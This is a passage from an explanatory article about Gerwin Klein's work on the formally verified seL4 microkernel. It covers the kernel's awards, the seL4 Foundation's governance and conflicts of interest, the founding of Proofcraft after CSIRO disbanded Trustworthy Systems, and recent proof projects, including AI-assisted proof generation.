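| 2022 | Software System Award | Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) | 14 team members |

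The seL4 Foundation's *seL4, an award-winning technology* dates the MIT list to 2011. Klein's profile also places it under 2011 but calls it the 2010 list. The Hall of Fame honours influential papers that are at least ten years old. In its citation, SIGOPS credits the 13 authors with a kernel that performs as well as the best of its kind and "whose behavior can be precisely predicted for any input".

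ACM announced its 2022 Software System Award in 2023, so some reports give the later year. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 receives the ACM Software System Award!*, the award recognises the security proofs, the binary proof and the timing analysis as well as the original theorem. ACM also credited seL4 with giving rise to the discipline of proof engineering.

ANU's *Transformative Innovations Recognized by World's Largest Computing Society* (2023) names the recipients as June Andronick, David Cock, Philip Derrin, Dhammika Elkaduwe, Kevin Elphinstone, Kai Engelhardt, Gernot Heiser, Gerwin Klein, Rafal Kolanski, Toby Murray, Michael Norrish, Thomas Sewell, Harvey Tuch and Simon Winwood. All except Murray, the first author of the confidentiality paper, co-wrote the 2009 paper. No team based in Australia had won the award before.

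In 2023 DARPA also gave its Game Changer award to the HACMS programme as a whole, not specifically to seL4. Klein's profile lists only two awards that he did not share with co-authors or the seL4 team, both from Munich, one for his degree and one for his thesis.

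## What has Klein done at Proofcraft since 2021?

In April 2020, a year before he left CSIRO, Klein helped to found the seL4 Foundation, a non-profit that raises money for seL4 and oversees its development. It is part of the Linux Foundation, and its first members were Data61, UNSW and four companies. CSIRO (2020) announced that Heiser would chair the board, which also included Klein and June Andronick, then leader of Trustworthy Systems.

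The foundation separates funding from technical decisions. Its board raises funds and decides how to spend them, and companies that pay for premium membership get a seat on it. A Technical Steering Committee sets the rules for changing seL4 and appoints committers, the people who can approve a change. Heiser (2021) explained in *Where is seL4 Heading?* that nobody can buy a place on this committee or committer status. Every change must also pass the tests and the proofs.

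Klein, Heiser and Andronick held guaranteed board seats for renewable five-year terms, and by April 2021 Klein was reporting to the board as chair of the technical committee.

### Leaving CSIRO

On 1 April 2021 Andronick (2021) told seL4 users and developers that she, Klein and Rafal Kolanski would leave CSIRO on 13 April to start a company. Kolanski, a former doctoral student of Klein's, had co-written the 2009 paper. Proofcraft (2026) gives its founding date as 14 April 2021. Andronick became its chief executive and Klein its chief scientist. They presented the company at two online launches on 11 and 12 May.

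CSIRO's decision to disband Trustworthy Systems became public about a week later, after the founders had announced their departure. The group was already shrinking. Heiser (2022), in *The seL4 Foundation*, counts 38 people in its core seL4 team in January 2020 and 26 a year later.

A CSIRO spokesperson told iTnews that formal methods were "a mature area of technology" with good support elsewhere (*Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS*). Data61 was also moving its money towards artificial intelligence. CSIRO (2021) expected the changes to affect up to 70 people and to create about 100 positions. In June the chief executive, Larry Marshall, gave a Senate hearing a commercial reason for dropping the seL4 team (Sadler, *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped*). Because seL4 was mature and open source, Marshall saw little prospect of building an industry on it, and thought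 a company based on it was "not really feasible in Australia".

Heiser (2021) replied on his blog in *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*, comparing CSIRO's argument to calling combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. He wrote that seL4 could not yet guarantee that urgent tasks would finish on time, that nobody had verified it for processors with several cores, and that verifying device drivers, file systems and applications still cost too much. He also objected that CSIRO had returned US Air Force money for work on timing channels. He argued that nobody could trust an AI system with their life if a hacker could bypass it through the software underneath.

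Heiser seems to have been right about the research, since much of what Proofcraft has proved since then was on his lists of unfinished work. It is less clear who was right about the business. Proofcraft was about seven weeks old when Marshall doubted that such a company was feasible, and it is still operating. But the American company General Dynamics bought the group's earlier spin-out, Open Kernel Labs, and later closed the Australian office. Proofcraft's main public funders are British, American and German government agencies, so Marshall may have been right that there was little demand in Australia.

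Within a day, UNSW offered to support the remaining team, which it funded until the end of 2021. By Heiser's count, 13 people stayed, ten moved to other jobs in the seL4 community and ten left the community. Proofcraft took over verifying the kernel, while the university group concentrated on the software around it. In 2022 the two groups shared a building on the UNSW campus, according to UNSW's *seL4 Summit gathers the global seL4 ecosystem*.

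### Overlapping roles

Proofcraft joined the seL4 Foundation in September 2021. A month later, Heiser (2021) announced in *Interim endorsement for Proofcraft as a trusted service provider* that the foundation had endorsed the company for services such as verification and training. UNSW had also received an interim endorsement, in August. The board would usually have decided on it, but Klein (2021) recorded in *Interim Endorsement of UNSW as service provider* that all the relevant members had declared a conflict of interest and asked the technical committee to decide instead. The committee approved the endorsement by email vote.

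Such conflicts were hard to avoid, because an endorsement is a judgement about competence and few people could judge work on the seL4 proofs without having worked on them. The board's Compliance Committee, which was responsible for endorsements, consisted of Andronick and Klein, who had co-founded Proofcraft, and Heiser, who led the UNSW group. Passing the UNSW decision to the technical committee brought in more people, but Heiser and Proofcraft's three founders belonged to that committee too. The board had discussed the problem in June, when it called an unbiased, open process essential and asked the technical committee to propose one.

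The same overlap affected spending. The 2021 budget in the seL4 Foundation's *Minutes of the 5th Meeting of the seL4 Board* (2021) included $10,000 for two weeks of software work by Klein, who declared an interest in it. Heiser declared an interest in payments to UNSW staff, and Andronick in her salary as the foundation's part-time chief executive. She still runs both the foundation and Proofcraft.

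None of this affects whether a proof is valid, because the seL4 proofs are open source and critics can rerun them in Isabelle. The declarations matter more for decisions that a machine can't check, such as which proof to pay for next.

### What the company has proved

Proofcraft's main seL4 projects had reached this stage by August 2026:

| Project | Results | Funder | Not yet covered |
|---|---|---|---|
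| seL4 on 64-bit Arm | Correctness (2024), integrity (2025), confidentiality (August 2026) | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | System start-up, where work has begun; the compiler; timing channels |
| Mixed-criticality seL4 | Correctness on RISC-V (June 2026) | DARPA, for the 64-bit Arm version | The 64-bit Arm proof, which is under way; integrity and confidentiality; proof that a system meets its deadlines |
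| One kernel per core | Progress report (April 2026) | Germany's Cyberagentur | A finished proof; the project runs until August 2028 |

The NCSC, the British government's cyber security agency, first looked at seL4 in 2016. In June 2022 it announced funding for the UNSW group, with part of the money going to Proofcraft for the 64-bit Arm proofs. Most smartphones use this architecture, and it was one of the largest gaps Heiser listed in 2021.

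The team could not simply rerun the older security proofs. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, describes two kinds of kernel object that the older proofs did not cover. One holds the state of a virtual processor for a guest operating system, and the other holds a thread's floating-point numbers. The kernel loads their contents into the processor's registers, where they may remain after it switches to another program. If a program leaves part of a secret key in a floating-point register and a program from another partition runs next, the team had to prove that the second program cannot read the key. Barry writes that this required new proof techniques.

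Proofcraft also made confidentiality easier to use. In June 2026 it delivered a verified change that lets a system load one timetable for switching between partitions during start-up and another for normal operation. Developers previously had to compile a fixed timetable into the kernel. A guest Linux system might need long time slices while starting up, but keeping them afterwards would make everything else slow to respond.

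### Sharing time and processors

A mixed-criticality system runs critical and less critical software on the same processor. Suppose a network driver has high priority because it must respond quickly, and a thread that controls an engine has lower priority. If an attacker makes the driver loop forever, the engine thread may never run. The mixed-criticality version of seL4 lets a designer limit the driver to, say, 2 milliseconds in every 10.

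These limits required changes throughout the kernel. Heiser described the verification as ongoing in May 2021, and Proofcraft completed the correctness proof for RISC-V five years later. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026), work on that proof and the unfinished one for 64-bit Arm also uncovered several of the problems fixed in that version.

According to the theorem, the kernel handles time as its specification describes. The theorem does not guarantee that the engine thread will meet its deadline, which also depends on how long the thread and the kernel take to run. In 2021 Heiser called a formal framework for guaranteeing deadlines a significant research challenge that had no funding.

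The 2009 proof assumes that only one kernel operation happens at a time, which can fail when the kernel runs on several processor cores. If two cores ran the same kernel, one could change a list while the other was reading it, and the proof would have to cover every possible order of these steps. Proofcraft is avoiding most of this difficulty by giving each core its own copy of seL4. Each copy still performs one operation at a time, so the team can build on the existing proofs, while applications can use several cores.

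Klein presented this work at a Cyberagentur meeting in April 2026. The German agency funds the work through a joint project between Proofcraft and Kry10, a New Zealand company that builds an operating system on seL4. The division between cores is static, so the kernel cannot simply move a thread from a busy core to an idle one. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025), David Cock, a member of the original proof team, calls this design "the agreed path to multicore seL4". But Cock, who now builds systems for servers with hundreds of cores, adds that some of the design's limitations may require changes to the kernel.

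### The next 700 platforms

Klein's 2025 talk "The next 700 verified seL4 platforms" addressed the problem that seL4's proofs are of little use to an engineer whose circuit board they do not cover. A platform is a particular board or chip, with its own memory layout and devices. When the project began in 2024, seL4 ran on 29 platforms, but the proofs held for only five, one for each main architecture variant. Three of those five were among the 22 Arm platforms, which gives the 13% in Klein's abstract.

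The processors were often similar enough, but constants such as the address where memory begins differed, and the proofs depended on their exact values. For example, an invented board might have memory starting at 0x80000000 and a timer occupying the 4,096 bytes from 0x10000000. The proof requires that the timer and the memory do not overlap. With fixed numbers, Isabelle can compare them directly, and later steps can use the results.

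On a second board, memory starts at 0x40000000. The timer still lies below it, so the change is harmless. But a proof step that relies on the old number may now fail, with an error message about the internals of a very large proof. The engineer who changed the address probably cannot fix the proof, so a verification expert has to.

A proof with parameters replaces the number with a variable and states what the proof needs to know about it. In simplified form:

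```
before:  the theorem holds when memory starts at 0x80000000

after:   the theorem holds for every start address m, if
           m is a multiple of 4,096, and
           the timer ends at or below m
```

The proof experts do this once. For the second board, a program only has to check that 0x40000000 is a multiple of 4,096 and that the timer, which ends at 0x10001000, is below it. If a third board had its timer in the middle of memory, the check would fail and show which condition the board didn't meet. The difficult part is finding conditions strong enough for the proof that real boards can still meet.

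Klein reported that the share of Arm platforms that were verified had risen in a year from 13% to 90%, or roughly 20 of the 22. Somebody had also added a new platform, and the proofs held for it without any work by a proof engineer. In April 2026 Proofcraft gave a figure of 100%, presumably for the same group of platforms.

These percentages count platforms, but seL4 also has more than 120 configuration options, and a verified platform does not have a proof for every combination of them. The check also does not establish that the constants describe the real board. If an engineer enters the wrong timer address, the conditions may still hold, but the theorem will not apply to that board.

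DARPA pays for this work through PROVERS, a programme to make formal methods usable by engineers who don't specialise in them. Proofcraft is part of a team led by Collins Aerospace, and the team's project runs until September 2027. In a simulation that included real hardware, Collins has already run its mission software for uncrewed aircraft unchanged in a virtual machine on seL4. Boeing's engineers had started the same way with the Little Bird helicopter.

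Cheaper proofs will not help much if customers have no reason to ask for them. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Andronick describes her work on a European standard for operating system security. The draft did not mention formal verification, so a company with a verified kernel would also have had to produce weaker evidence, such as a scan of its source code for memory errors. The drafters have accepted her three additions, on correctness, integrity and confidentiality, but the standard is not yet final.

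Klein has also continued to do theoretical work. He wrote *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions*, a 2026 paper for the Symposium on Logic in Computer Science (LICS), with Benjamin Kaminski and others. It gives algebraic rules for reasoning about processes that repeat until nothing changes, like the bytecode verifier in Klein's thesis.

### AI and the cost of proof

The seL4 proofs have become a test for AI systems. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) uses how much work they took to explain why industry rarely verifies software, and expects AI to change this. In July 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4. An earlier system had proved 88 out of 1,077. In the new system, a small language model suggests the next step, Isabelle tries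 it, and other tools look for counterexamples so that the search can abandon hopeless attempts.

People had already divided the large proof into these theorems and written their statements. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can write specifications or find invariants, which took much of the effort in 2009.

AI companies have also taken an interest in the code that the proofs don't cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the problems fixed in seL4 17.0.0, a release that concentrated on unverified code. It did not mention there how Anthropic found them. Klein seems to have made no public statement about AI-written proofs.
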